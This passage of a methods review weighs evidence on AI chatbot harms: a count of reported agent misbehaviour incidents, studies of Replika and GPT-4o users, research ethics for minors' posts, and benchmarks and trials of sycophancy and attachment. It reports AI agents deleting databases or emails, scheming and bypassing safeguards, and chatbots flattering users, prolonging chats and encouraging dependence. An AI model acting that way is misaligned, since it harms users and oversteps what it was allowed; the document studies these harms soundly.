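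The test also can't show how many of the 895 credible reports are false. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only one screened report in 200 reached the cut-off. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the other reports, about 365 of the 895 would be false. A test of 52 posts would probably not include an error that rare.

### How much of the rise the comparison explains

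| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Screened reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened reports | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 times |

If the rate had stayed at 2.1 incidents per 1,000 screened reports, the last month would have had about 110 incidents. The growth in reports can therefore account for a rise from 65 to about 110, but not for the other 200 or so incidents.

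Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the growth. Daily incidents grew by about 47% a month, and by about 27% a month in a regression that accounted for both comparison series. A constant false positive rate doesn't explain it either. If 0.1% of screened reports had been wrongly counted as incidents in both months, true incidents would have risen from about 34 to 266, which is faster than the published growth. False positives could create the trend only if their rate rose, perhaps because Claude misreads screenshots of agents more often than screenshots of ordinary chats.

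The most important unknown is how much the use of agents grew. Companies released several models with stronger agent abilities during the study, and OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. Agents can do harm that a chatbot that only answers questions can't, such as deleting a database they have access to. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, incidents could have tripled even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use as a possible explanation, alongside more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave. They acknowledge that they would need the total number of interactions to separate these explanations.

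Neither comparison series can fill that gap, because both include complaints about every kind of AI. A better comparison would count posts about agents completing tasks successfully. If those posts had also tripled, greater use would be the more likely explanation.

Changes in collection and reporting may have added to the rise. The search terms included "openclaw", a product that was not yet available when the study period began. Other users may also have learned from the story of the deleted emails to recognise such failures and take screenshots. Reports without a transcript were supposed to score 0, so if more users attached evidence, the number of incidents per 1,000 reports would rise even if agents behaved as before.

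Some press coverage presented a rise in reports as a rise in how often chatbots misbehave. The news site Common Dreams (2026) wrote that chatbots were scheming against users nearly five times as often as in October, although nobody had measured that rate. An expert quoted in the same article said that marketing would lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks. That alone could increase the number of reports.

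Later figures don't show steady growth. The centre's monitoring project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). June must have had only about half as many as the last month of the original study. If growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had nearly 2,000. The February and March figures may have been a temporary peak, or the observatory may have changed its methods, which the article doesn't discuss. The July figure suggests a sharp rise when compared with June, but almost no change from the end of the original study.

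### Comparing people before and after they start

A well-measured rise in harm still leaves open what caused it. The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare the same people before and after they start using a chatbot. But their lives change for other reasons too, so researchers add a group of people who didn't start and subtract that group's change. This is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, it works as follows:

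| Share of posts that express loneliness | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start using a companion | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Similar people who don't | 4% | 5% | +1 point |

The estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. It is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the companion, an assumption called parallel trends.

Matching makes this assumption more believable. Researchers use people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to start using a companion, called the propensity score, and then compare users and non-users with similar scores. Matching can only account for what the earlier posts reveal. If someone never mentioned a divorce, the researchers won't know to match them with someone else who was getting divorced.

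Matching on averages can also hide a decline that was already under way. Suppose the share of lonely posts in one group rises from 2% to 4%, 6% and 8% over four half-years, and its members start using a companion halfway through. Their average is 3% in the first year and 7% in the second. If a matched group stays at 3% throughout, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 points, even though the companion did not change the trend. Conversely, people who start using a companion at their lowest point may recover without its help, which would make it look beneficial.

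### Reddit users who joined Replika communities

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined matching with difference-in-differences. They found 10,643 people who posted on r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025, and kept the 3,451 who used the phrase "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika community.

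The three comparison groups came from communities about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; communities about voice assistants such as Alexa; and r/aww and r/movies. Members of the last group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned them dates with the same spread as the Replika users' dates. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how often their earlier posts expressed distress. Matching left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

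The table shows how much more the Replika users' language changed than each comparison group's, apparently in percentage points of their posts and comments.

| Language about | Other chatbots (5,849 people) | Voice assistants (5,657) | r/aww and r/movies (6,770) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
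| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

A separate comparison of the matched groups, without the regression, found a difference of 63% to 106% in loneliness and 28% to 52% in suicidal thoughts. These relative figures can describe the same change as a rise of half a point or one point, though they sound far more alarming. If lonely posts rise from 0.6% to 1.2% of what a person writes, they have doubled, which is an increase of 0.6 percentage points.

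The loneliness result comes mostly from changes in the comparison groups. The paper lists a change of +0.03 for Replika users and −0.30 to −0.47 for the others. Replika users therefore seem to have stayed about as lonely as before, while people in the comparison groups expressed less loneliness in their posts. This is evidence of harm only if Replika users would otherwise have improved too. Suicidal thoughts, by contrast, rose among Replika users (+0.12) and fell by 0.10 to 0.19 in the comparison groups.

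Yuan and colleagues report that they checked the assumption of parallel trends. Such a check can reveal a slow decline but easily miss a sudden loss just before someone joins. One of the 18 companion users they interviewed had lost a partner and chose, as a girlfriend, a celebrity character with a similar outlook. If such a person wrote more about grief over the following year, the bereavement would explain the increase at least as well as the chatbot would.

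Treating a person's first post in a Replika community as their starting date is another weakness, because they may have begun using the app long before. Some people may have joined the community because something had gone wrong. The collection of r/replika posts begins in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, so some of the measured distress may come from losing that feature. Repeating the analysis without people who joined in the weeks after the change would show how much it affected the results.

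Changes in language are also an imperfect measure of mental health. The researchers used classifiers trained on communities such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch, which were about 90% accurate. Suppose 1% of posts truly express suicidal thoughts, and a classifier has 90% recall and 90% specificity. It would flag 10.8% of posts, and only about one in 12 of those would be flagged correctly. A change of one percentage point in flagged posts could therefore come from people writing about different subjects. For example, a classifier may label "My Replika keeps me company when I'm lonely" as a lonely post even if the writer feels better than before. Excluding posts in Replika communities from the measurements would reduce this problem.

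The study follows the same people over time, so it is better evidence of an effect than people's own explanations. But it estimates what happened after people joined a Replika community, and the effect of using Replika could be quite different.

### When a company changes the product

A sudden product change can serve as a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens. A personal crisis may lead someone to download a companion chatbot, but it doesn't determine when the company changes the product. These changes show how losing or altering a companion affects users, not how using it affected them, because people may grieve for a companion whether it was helping or harming them.

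*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play. Afterwards, users expressed more sadness and loss, used more terms related to mental health problems, and wrote more about refunds and their anger at the company. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't establish cause, and they followed it with an experiment based on a hypothetical scenario.

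An unpopular update changes who posts. Suppose 1,000 people post in an ordinary month and 5% of them express distress. After an update, the same 1,000 post as before, but another 500 arrive to complain, and 40% of the newcomers express distress. The share expressing distress rises from 5% to 17%, although the regular members feel no worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by following accounts that were active before the update and comparing them with users of another companion app that didn't change.

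Researchers can study several dates on which OpenAI changed ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company updated its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update after a week because users complained of excessive flattery, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, but soon restored the older model for paying users after a backlash. It ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

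Users who wanted GPT-4o back posted under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of these posts. About 13% described practical reliance, such as building GPT-4o into daily work, about 27% expressed an emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both, so about a third mentioned at least one. Practical reliance is not the same as dependence, since losing any useful tool can disrupt someone's work.

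*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,400 posts by theme. Personal experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.9%, collective action 10.9%, and user rights and AI governance 9.7%. Many people were therefore campaigning for a choice of model as well as describing a loss. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments on the August switch. One Japanese user reported crying all morning, and an English-speaking user complained that the new model struggled with reasoning.

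These posts show that some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o, but they can't show how the switch affected ChatGPT users in general, because people who were indifferent or preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. They also don't establish that the newer models were colder. In March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* said its researchers knew of no earlier published study that had tested such claims.

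GPT-4o's return for paying users could allow a stronger test of whether losing the model caused distress. Researchers could follow people who had written about a GPT-4o companion before August 2025 and had mentioned whether they paid. If distress rose among both paying and non-paying users after OpenAI removed the model but fell sooner among those who got it back, the loss would be a likely cause. The model returned quickly, which leaves only a short period to measure, and people who pay may differ from those who don't.

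Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s took effect on 25 November 2025, but there seems to be no published study of how it affected teenagers. A natural study would compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after that date. The company announced the ban weeks earlier, so some teenagers may have changed their habits early. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes age enforcement as weak and easy to evade with a false age, so others may have kept their access. If losing access cut late-night use by 10 percentage points, but 40% of the younger group kept their access, the comparison would show a fall of only 6 points.

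Teenagers who evade the ban may stop mentioning their age, so researchers could identify teenagers who stated their age before the October announcement and follow their accounts afterwards. They would still miss anyone who opened a new account.

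## Ethics of studying posts by minors

Following teenagers' Reddit accounts to see how a ban affected them could produce valuable evidence, but neither the teenagers nor their parents would have agreed to take part. Every study of minors' posts has this problem. A teenager who asks strangers how to stop using Character.AI wants advice, and probably doesn't expect a university to store the post, estimate the writer's age and publish part of the story. Yet teenagers' own descriptions of their experiences are scarce, and they differ from what adults report.

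*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from two subreddits for teenagers with 139 posts from six subreddits for parents, all about young people's use of AI companions. Emotional support or companionship appeared as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. Sexual or age-inappropriate content appeared as a risk in 6% of the teenagers' posts and 47% of the parents'. Parents often post after finding something alarming, so these figures don't describe families in general. But researchers who read only the parents' posts would probably conclude that sexual content was the main problem, and would miss much of what teenagers value in these chatbots.

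### Why review boards often let these studies proceed

At American universities, an institutional review board checks research on people before it begins. The federal rules define a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact or intervene, or whose identifiable private information they use. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody would observe it or make it public. Boards often decide that a pseudonymous post on an open forum isn't identifiable private information.

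Namvarpour and colleagues' institutional review board ruled that their r/CharacterAI study did not involve human subjects. Their study of 260 communities received the same ruling because it used public material and the researchers had no contact with users. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts about time management, cites the federal definition of human subjects and adds that the researchers collected no usernames or posting histories. The study of Replika screenshots, by contrast, received its board's approval.

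American research rules give children extra protections, which normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. These protections don't apply if a review board has decided that a study isn't human subjects research. Researchers who survey a 15-year-old about chatbots will usually need a parent's permission, but they can analyse the same teenager's public post about suicidal thoughts without asking either of them.

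Even if the ruling is that the federal rules don't apply, the study could still hurt someone. Gliniecka, in *The ethics of publicly available data research*, observes that some researchers who receive an exemption start collecting data without considering ethics further. A British team had approval for a study of r/schizophrenia posts about receiving a diagnosis. The subreddit required its moderators' permission for all research, but the team had not contacted them, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025). After members complained about the lack of consent and the risk that readers could identify them, the researchers apologised for the distress and retracted the paper in 2024.

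Researchers who study Reddit often say little about ethics. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (Reagle, 2022) cites a review of 727 Reddit studies published between 2010 and May 2020. Only 13.9% of them mentioned a review board or ethics review, while 28.5% used exact quotations and 9.4% included identifiable usernames. *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer et al., 2024) examined 134 Reddit papers that did discuss ethics and still found gaps in what the researchers had considered.

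### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public posts. It covers information about anyone who can reasonably be identified, including many people who use a pseudonym. It applies to researchers based in the EU and can also apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people in it.

A post about depression or self-harm contains health data, which researchers can use only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent, a law that authorises the research, or the person having "manifestly" made the information public. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explains these grounds in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), issued for consultation in April 2026. The draft sets a high threshold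 for the third ground. Researchers should check that the person actively chose to publish the information and knew it would be public.

One of the draft's examples is a study of how social media affects young adults' wellbeing. The researchers may use health information from public profiles because users had to change a setting to make their profiles public. They replace identifying details with codes, inform users through the platform and let them object. The example is hard to apply to Reddit, where posts in ordinary subreddits are public from the start. Posting is still deliberate, but a 14-year-old may not understand how long copies will last or who can search them. The GDPR also calls for special care with children's data, including when researchers weigh their own interests against a child's rights.

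Using parents' posts may be harder to justify legally than using teenagers' own posts. Under the draft, health information that a friend or relative posts about someone does not count as information that person has made public. A mother who describes finding a chatbot app after her daughter harmed herself has disclosed her daughter's health information, so researchers would need another legal ground to use it.

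People have the right to object to the use of their data and to have it erased, although both rights have exceptions for research. Researchers who destroy every username and post number protect writers if the data leak, but can no longer find and remove a particular teenager's posts on request. Keeping the post numbers in a separate encrypted file until publication would let researchers fulfill such requests until then.

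### What users think, and why consent is difficult

Reagle cites a survey of Twitter users in which few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first, though their answers depended heavily on who was doing the research and what it was about. But when Reagle interviewed 30 Reddit users about deleting posts, most were not very worried about copies surviving elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect them to the writer's identity or other activity.

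After the schizophrenia paper, members of that subreddit voted to keep the rule requiring moderators' approval. The moderators also let members opt out of research by displaying a tag beside their usernames, but nobody used it. This doesn't show that everyone was willing to take part, since some may not have noticed the tag and others may not have wanted to label themselves in public.

Asking each writer for consent would respect their wishes but could cause harm. A message from a stranger who has read a post about self-harm may frighten a teenager. Asking for a parent's permission could be worse, because the teenager would have to reveal the post and perhaps a habit they had kept secret. Some teenagers on r/CharacterAI hid how much they used the site because they feared being judged. Requiring parental permission would also probably exclude many teenagers whose parents don't know about the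 problem.

The Association of Internet Researchers recognises in its guidelines that consent can be difficult. According to Retraction Watch, it urges researchers to reduce harm by considering what they ask, how they handle sensitive data, and what could go wrong during storage and publication. A researcher Reagle interviewed valued the guidelines for treating ethics as a series of decisions made throughout a project.

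### Inferring age and sending posts to a model

Researchers studying teenagers can include only people who state their age, infer age from other clues, or choose communities meant for teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues inferred age in both of their teen studies, while Berkane and colleagues relied on r/teenagers and r/TeenagersButBetter. Choosing communities meant for teenagers avoids having to judge each person's age, but misses teenagers who post only in chatbot communities.

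Inferring a poster's age creates new information about them. A post may mention homework and a secret relationship with a chatbot, but a file that labels the poster as a probable minor who is emotionally dependent would be more useful to a blackmailer or an advertiser. Age classifiers also make many mistakes. Researchers can limit the risk by storing labels separately from usernames and deleting the labels after the analysis.

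A study can include minors even if the researchers don't try to infer anyone's age. Any large sample from r/CharacterAI before the ban probably includes some. In the study of Replika reviews on Google Play, 21 reviewers identified themselves as minors, although nobody had searched for them. Researchers who study companion chatbots therefore need to protect every writer as a possible minor, even in studies meant to be about adults.

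Researchers who use a commercial model send the posts to another company. About 94% of the r/CharacterAI posts that Namvarpour and colleagues sent to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were left out of their final analysis. In the larger study, they also sent every quotation to an OpenAI embedding model. They discuss the sensitivity of the posts at length, but their ethics sections don't address what OpenAI could do with the posts.

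*r/ADHD* notes that OpenAI's terms exclude data submitted through its API from training by default. The company may still keep a copy for a time. Researchers can avoid sending posts to an outside company by running an open-weight model on their university's computers, but they would have to test whether it classifies posts as well. If they use a commercial service, they can first remove usernames, links and place names, and filter by keyword so that they send fewer posts.

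### Deleted posts and named communities

Excluding deleted posts respects writers' wishes but can bias a study. Namvarpour and colleagues excluded posts that the archive marked as deleted. However, the archive may not have marked posts that it copied before their writers deleted them, so the 318 posts in the corpus may include some deleted ones.

*r/ADHD* left out posts deleted before archiving and confirmed that every post it paraphrased was still public when the paper was written. Researchers could instead count deleted posts in their totals but never quote or paraphrase them. This reduces bias and avoids drawing attention to a particular story, but it still uses words that the writer tried to withdraw.

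Naming the community that posts came from helps readers judge who might be missing, but it also makes a particular post much easier to find. Namvarpour and colleagues named r/CharacterAI in their first teen study. In the 260-community study, they listed the communities in an appendix but did not attach their names to individual accounts. The second approach works well when there are many communities. For a small group of people trying to quit, a general description such as "a recovery forum" may be safer, with the name available to reviewers in confidence.

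Researchers can also ask moderators for permission and advice, and should do so where a community's rules require it. Moderators know what has upset members before and which details would identify someone. But they can't consent on behalf of every member, and some moderators may want to protect a product or the community's reputation. If moderators could veto any study, researchers might be unable to examine harm in the communities where people are least willing to discuss it.

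### Testing whether a disguise works

Researchers often reword quotations so that readers can't find the originals. Reagle tested whether this works with 22 published reports based on Reddit posts. He searched for phrases of more than ten words using Google, Reddit's search and RedditSearch, which used the Pushshift archive. He found at least one source for each of the three reports that quoted posts word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that claimed to reword them. In total, he located 38 of 41 phrases from the verbatim reports and at least 53 of about 135 from the others.

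The table shows results for some of the reports.

| How researchers presented the phrases | Phrases located |
|---|---|
| Word for word (three reports) | 38 of 41 |
| Reworded, but changing only names and places | 7 of 11 |
| Reworded, but with only slight changes to punctuation | 6 of 13 |
| Substantially rephrased | 0 of 4 |
| Reworded and then tested with searches | 0 of 8 |
| Reworded, from more than a dozen subreddits (two reports) | 0 of 24 |

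These numbers are small and come from very different studies, so they don't measure each method's effect precisely. They do show that light editing is a poor disguise, and that a source is harder to find when it could be in any of many communities. How researchers test their disguises also matters. One researcher had reworded phrases until Google no longer found them, but Reagle located 12 of the 17 by limiting Google to Reddit and using the year. He also found deleted posts behind phrases in four reports.

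Some failures to disguise quotations were mistakes. One team put original quotations in a draft, intending to paraphrase them later, but left some unchanged after swapping passages in and out during revision. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* suggests keeping a spreadsheet of each phrase, its source and its disguised version, then searching for every disguised phrase before publication.

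The risk of exposing a source grows with the number of excerpts. If a paper has 40 paraphrases and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to its source, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.95^40). Both teen studies paraphrase dozens of accounts, but unlike *r/ADHD*, neither reports searching for its paraphrases. Some excerpts from r/CharacterAI contain distinctive details, such as an exact weekly screen time. If that number also appears in the original post, it could identify the post even if every other word has changed.

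Reagle collected his reports in 2020 and 2021, and language models have since made rewording posts less effective at protecting their writers. His searches relied mainly on matching words. An embedding model, like the one used for topic modelling, compares meanings, so someone could download an archive of r/CharacterAI and rank every post by its similarity to a paraphrase. Using synonyms would offer little protection, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Reagle searched slowly and by hand, but a language model with search tools can now try many phrasings for each excerpt and read the account's other posts for clues to the writer's school or town.

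Researchers should test whether a paraphrase leads back to the original post by searching by meaning as well as by words. If the original appears in the first few dozen results, the paraphrase needs to be less specific. For example, an invented post might read "stayed up til 4 with my vampire prince bot and slept thru my chem final". Replacing "slept thru" with "missed" does little to disguise it, because the vampire, the hour and the exam remain. "One writer missed an exam after a night of chatting" could describe many posts, but it omits the romance, which may be important to the study.

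Composites combine details from several people, so they can preserve more of the experience without describing anyone in particular. But they can also create false evidence. If one teenager describes withdrawal, another relapse and a third lost friendships, a composite would give all three problems to one person, though the posts may describe no such person. Researchers should label composites clearly and never use them to show that problems occur together or in a particular order. One researcher told Reagle that an audience of sociologists was upset to learn that the quotations in a presentation were not authentic.

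Paraphrasing also makes a study harder to check. Readers can't tell whether the original was a joke, or whether the researcher made a mild complaint sound desperate. An independent colleague could compare a random sample of paraphrases with the originals in confidence and report how many changed the meaning. Readers still couldn't inspect the original posts, but they wouldn't have to rely only on the researcher's account.

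### Sharing data

Researchers can publish the full posts, publish only the post IDs, share data on request, or share nothing. Berkane and colleagues published their code and post IDs. *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (2024), a study of adolescents' posts, offers its data only on request, and the *r/ADHD* paper does not redistribute its corpus. Namvarpour and colleagues did not report post IDs in their r/CharacterAI paper.

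Post numbers protect users less than they appear to, because an independent archive may still return the text of deleted posts. The numbers can also be used to find usernames, so a list of relevant posts from r/teenagers is in effect a list of young people who have discussed AI companions. Berkane and colleagues warn that companies or individuals could use their filter and codebook to find and target vulnerable adolescents.

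If researchers withhold everything, others can't find coding errors or test a different classifier. For minors' posts, a reasonable compromise is to share the corpus under an agreement that bans contacting or re-identifying the posters. The researchers can still publish their codebook, counts and invented examples publicly.

### A post that suggests immediate danger

Researchers may read posts by teenagers who seem likely to hurt themselves. In one post that Berkane and colleagues describe, a user asked during a chatbot outage how to hold back thoughts of suicide. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus included disclosures about self-harm and suicide. Neither teen study describes a procedure for responding to a writer in immediate danger.

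Most such posts are old by the time researchers read them. A researcher reading the earliest posts in the r/CharacterAI corpus would have seen them more than two years after they were written. If a study collects new posts every day, help might still arrive in time. Before collection starts, the team should decide who will review alarming posts, how quickly, and what they will do on nights and weekends.

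If a post is recent, the researchers could report it through Reddit's tool for concerns about self-harm, alert the moderators, or send the person details of a crisis service. Reporting it to Reddit is usually the safest first step, because the company may have information about the account that the researchers lack. A direct message may reach someone nobody has answered, but it could also frighten them, and the researchers may not have the skills to handle further messages. Police can rarely find someone from a username alone, and a visit could do harm if the researchers mistook a role-play scene for a real crisis.

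Posts about immediate danger are rare, so most posts a program flags will probably be false alarms. A trained person has to read each flagged post before anyone contacts the writer. If the team can't provide this review, it should collect posts only after a delay and not claim to monitor anyone's safety.

### Asking young people directly

Interviews let teenagers agree, refuse or withdraw. Researchers can also check their ages and ask about experiences that a post leaves out, such as whether trouble at school began before they started using the chatbot. In Reagle's test, one report relied mostly on interviews, which search engines can't index, and he found neither of its two searchable phrases.

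Interviews with minors usually need a parent's permission, which changes who takes part. Suppose 1,000 teenagers are dependent on a chatbot, and the parents of 300 of them know. If half of those 300 take part, but only 5% of the other 700 do, researchers will interview 150 teenagers whose parents know and 35 whose parents don't. Teenagers whose parents know would make up 81% of the interviews, though they are only 30% of the dependent teenagers. American ethics boards can waive parental permission when it wouldn't protect the child, for example in research on neglected or abused children, but they must require another safeguard. Researchers can also interview 18-year-olds about what happened when they were 15, but those accounts rely on memory.

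Teenage advisers can help researchers study existing posts. They may recognise a joke or role-play convention that adult coders would take literally, and they can say whether a paraphrase still feels too revealing. They can also question a study's aims. In the 260-community corpus, for example, some writers supported limits on sexual content for minors but objected to losing characters they used for comfort and creative writing. But advisers can't consent for the people who wrote the posts, and a few confident volunteers may have little in common with a teenager who hides their chatbot use. Researchers should pay advisers and avoid showing them distressing posts.

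In data donation, a person downloads their own chat history and gives it to researchers. The history shows what the chatbot wrote over months, which a forum post can't, and the donor can remove parts before sharing it. The result is still selective, because donors may delete the most embarrassing conversations and people in serious trouble may not volunteer. Chats can contain private details about friends or relatives who haven't agreed to take part. Donation also depends on access to old conversations, which former teenage users of Character.AI may lose if the platform is sold without their accounts.

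## Comparison with laboratory tests, trials and company usage data

Researchers can fill gaps in what people post with donated chats, direct tests of chatbots, trials, user surveys and company data. Dependence is a useful example for comparing these sources because part of it happens in the chat and part in the rest of a person's life.

### Turning forum posts into tests

In a model test, or benchmark, researchers send a chatbot a prepared set of messages and score its replies. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, from forum posts. They found 698 posts on r/ChatGPT that contained the word "companion" and chose 53 with detailed personal accounts. From these they listed ways people relate to a chatbot, such as naming it, preferring it to people or using it as a therapist. Three language models then each wrote four messages for each of 31 of these behaviours, and the researchers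 removed four poor messages, leaving 368. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it seems to be the only one who truly understands them.

The researchers sent the messages to four models and had a fifth label the replies. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set limits. When users claimed that a chatbot was growing or learning, every model explained what it really was. But the models set fewer limits when users seemed vulnerable.

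The result doesn't depend on whether any poster told the truth, because anyone can send the same messages and read the replies. But it measures the chatbot's behaviour, not harm. For example, telling a lonely person "I'm here anytime" counts as encouraging companionship, though it may simply comfort them. The test also has some of the forum's bias, because someone who depends on ChatGPT but never calls it a companion could not have influenced the list.

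In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) used the same Reddit analysis to test what happens as a user grows more attached to a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a 22-year-old student and a 58-year-old widower, who each began with an ordinary question or small talk. Depending on the condition, the user then gradually treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection for it, relied on it in place of other people, did all three, or did none. The researchers ran each combination of four users, five conditions and eight chatbots five times, producing 800 conversations. Each user's background and opening message stayed the same across conditions, so a consistent difference between conditions comes from how the user behaved later.

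Two language models scored each reply from 0 (sets a limit) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). By the first model's scores, six of the eight chatbots gave more encouragement when the user escalated in all three ways, and the two versions of Claude were the exceptions. By the second model's scores, only four did. The two models ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, but the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest for the first model and 2.4 times for the second, largely because the first scored 52% of replies as 0 and the second only 9%. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, and Singh and colleagues say that human raters still need to check both.

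*CoMPASS* doesn't cover harm that the chatbot starts, such as Replika's messages about being lonely, which Laestadius and colleagues found in user posts. Researchers could test for this by having simulated users end conversations for different reasons. If a companion sent such messages in 60 of 200 conversations where the user left to meet friends, but in only 10 of 200 where the user left to go to bed, the difference would suggest that it discourages time with other people. The test would have to use the companion apps themselves, because *INTIMA* and *CoMPASS* tested general models, which may behave differently from Replika.

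### What short tests miss

Conversations in *CoMPASS* lasted at most 12 turns, while someone who sends a companion 20 messages a day for six months sends about 3,600. In one 36-turn run, a Grok model ended up supporting the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot. A single run can't show how common this is, but it suggests that short tests may understate the problem. The tests could also overstate it, because the simulated user had instructions to keep escalating even when the chatbot objected, and many real people would stop.

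*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) made the simulated user more responsive by training it on real conversations and giving it private thoughts that it reveals only if the chatbot earns its trust. The user withdraws if the chatbot lectures or rushes. Of the 28 chatbots tested in 20-turn conversations, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom. The test measures how well a chatbot supports someone, not whether the person becomes dependent on it. A chatbot that is very good at earning trust may be easier to depend on.

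Other tests use real users' messages. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 million English messages to ChatGPT for ones that led to flattery, excessive agreement, attempts to prolong the chat and similar behaviour. They kept 322 and rewrote others to make 647 more. They tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026. Grok-4.7 broke the researchers' rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6-Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, broke them in 67.3%.

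Forum studies can't follow changes between models this quickly or compare models on equal terms. But the researchers chose messages that had already drawn such replies from older models, so 13.8% isn't the rate in ordinary use. They also tested 16 models on later turns of real conversations. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of single messages. Part of the increase comes from conversations having more replies in which a model can break a rule.

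Tests of how chatbots respond to a crisis have similar limits. Diel and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 18 of which used prepared cases or benchmarks. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide, but they sometimes misjudged how serious a case was or gave inconsistent advice. The prepared messages may not resemble what people in crisis write. The studies also don't show how a bad reply affects a person, who might follow it, ignore it or call a friend.

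### Trials and the amount people use a chatbot

Trials can measure effects on people, but few have studied dependence. Diel and colleagues' review included 36 articles on dependence. They classified only one as experimental and one as following people over time. Another 19 were correlational studies using data from a single point in time.

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked).

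People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and also used ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

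The researchers did assign text and voice at random, so comparisons between those groups are stronger evidence. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than those who used text, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the expressive voice also led people to chat for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use went with more dependence. Adjusting for time leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping people talking, so it may make voice look better than it was.

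The participants were also very different from the people who post on Reddit about chatbot dependence. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot, the average participant chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The teenager on r/CharacterAI who reported 89 hours of screen time in a week averaged almost 13 hours a day. If only a quarter of that time went to Character.AI, the teenager still used it about seven times as much as the trial's heaviest user used a chatbot. A trial of this size can also easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of 981 participants will be affected (0.999^981).

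*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a later trial in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

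This design can show whether a more relationship-seeking chatbot changes people more, which the first trial could not. The single-conversation group also helps show what would have happened over the month with almost no chatbot use. But that group was in a separate trial, so the comparison works only if the participants in the two trials were similar and dropped out at similar rates.

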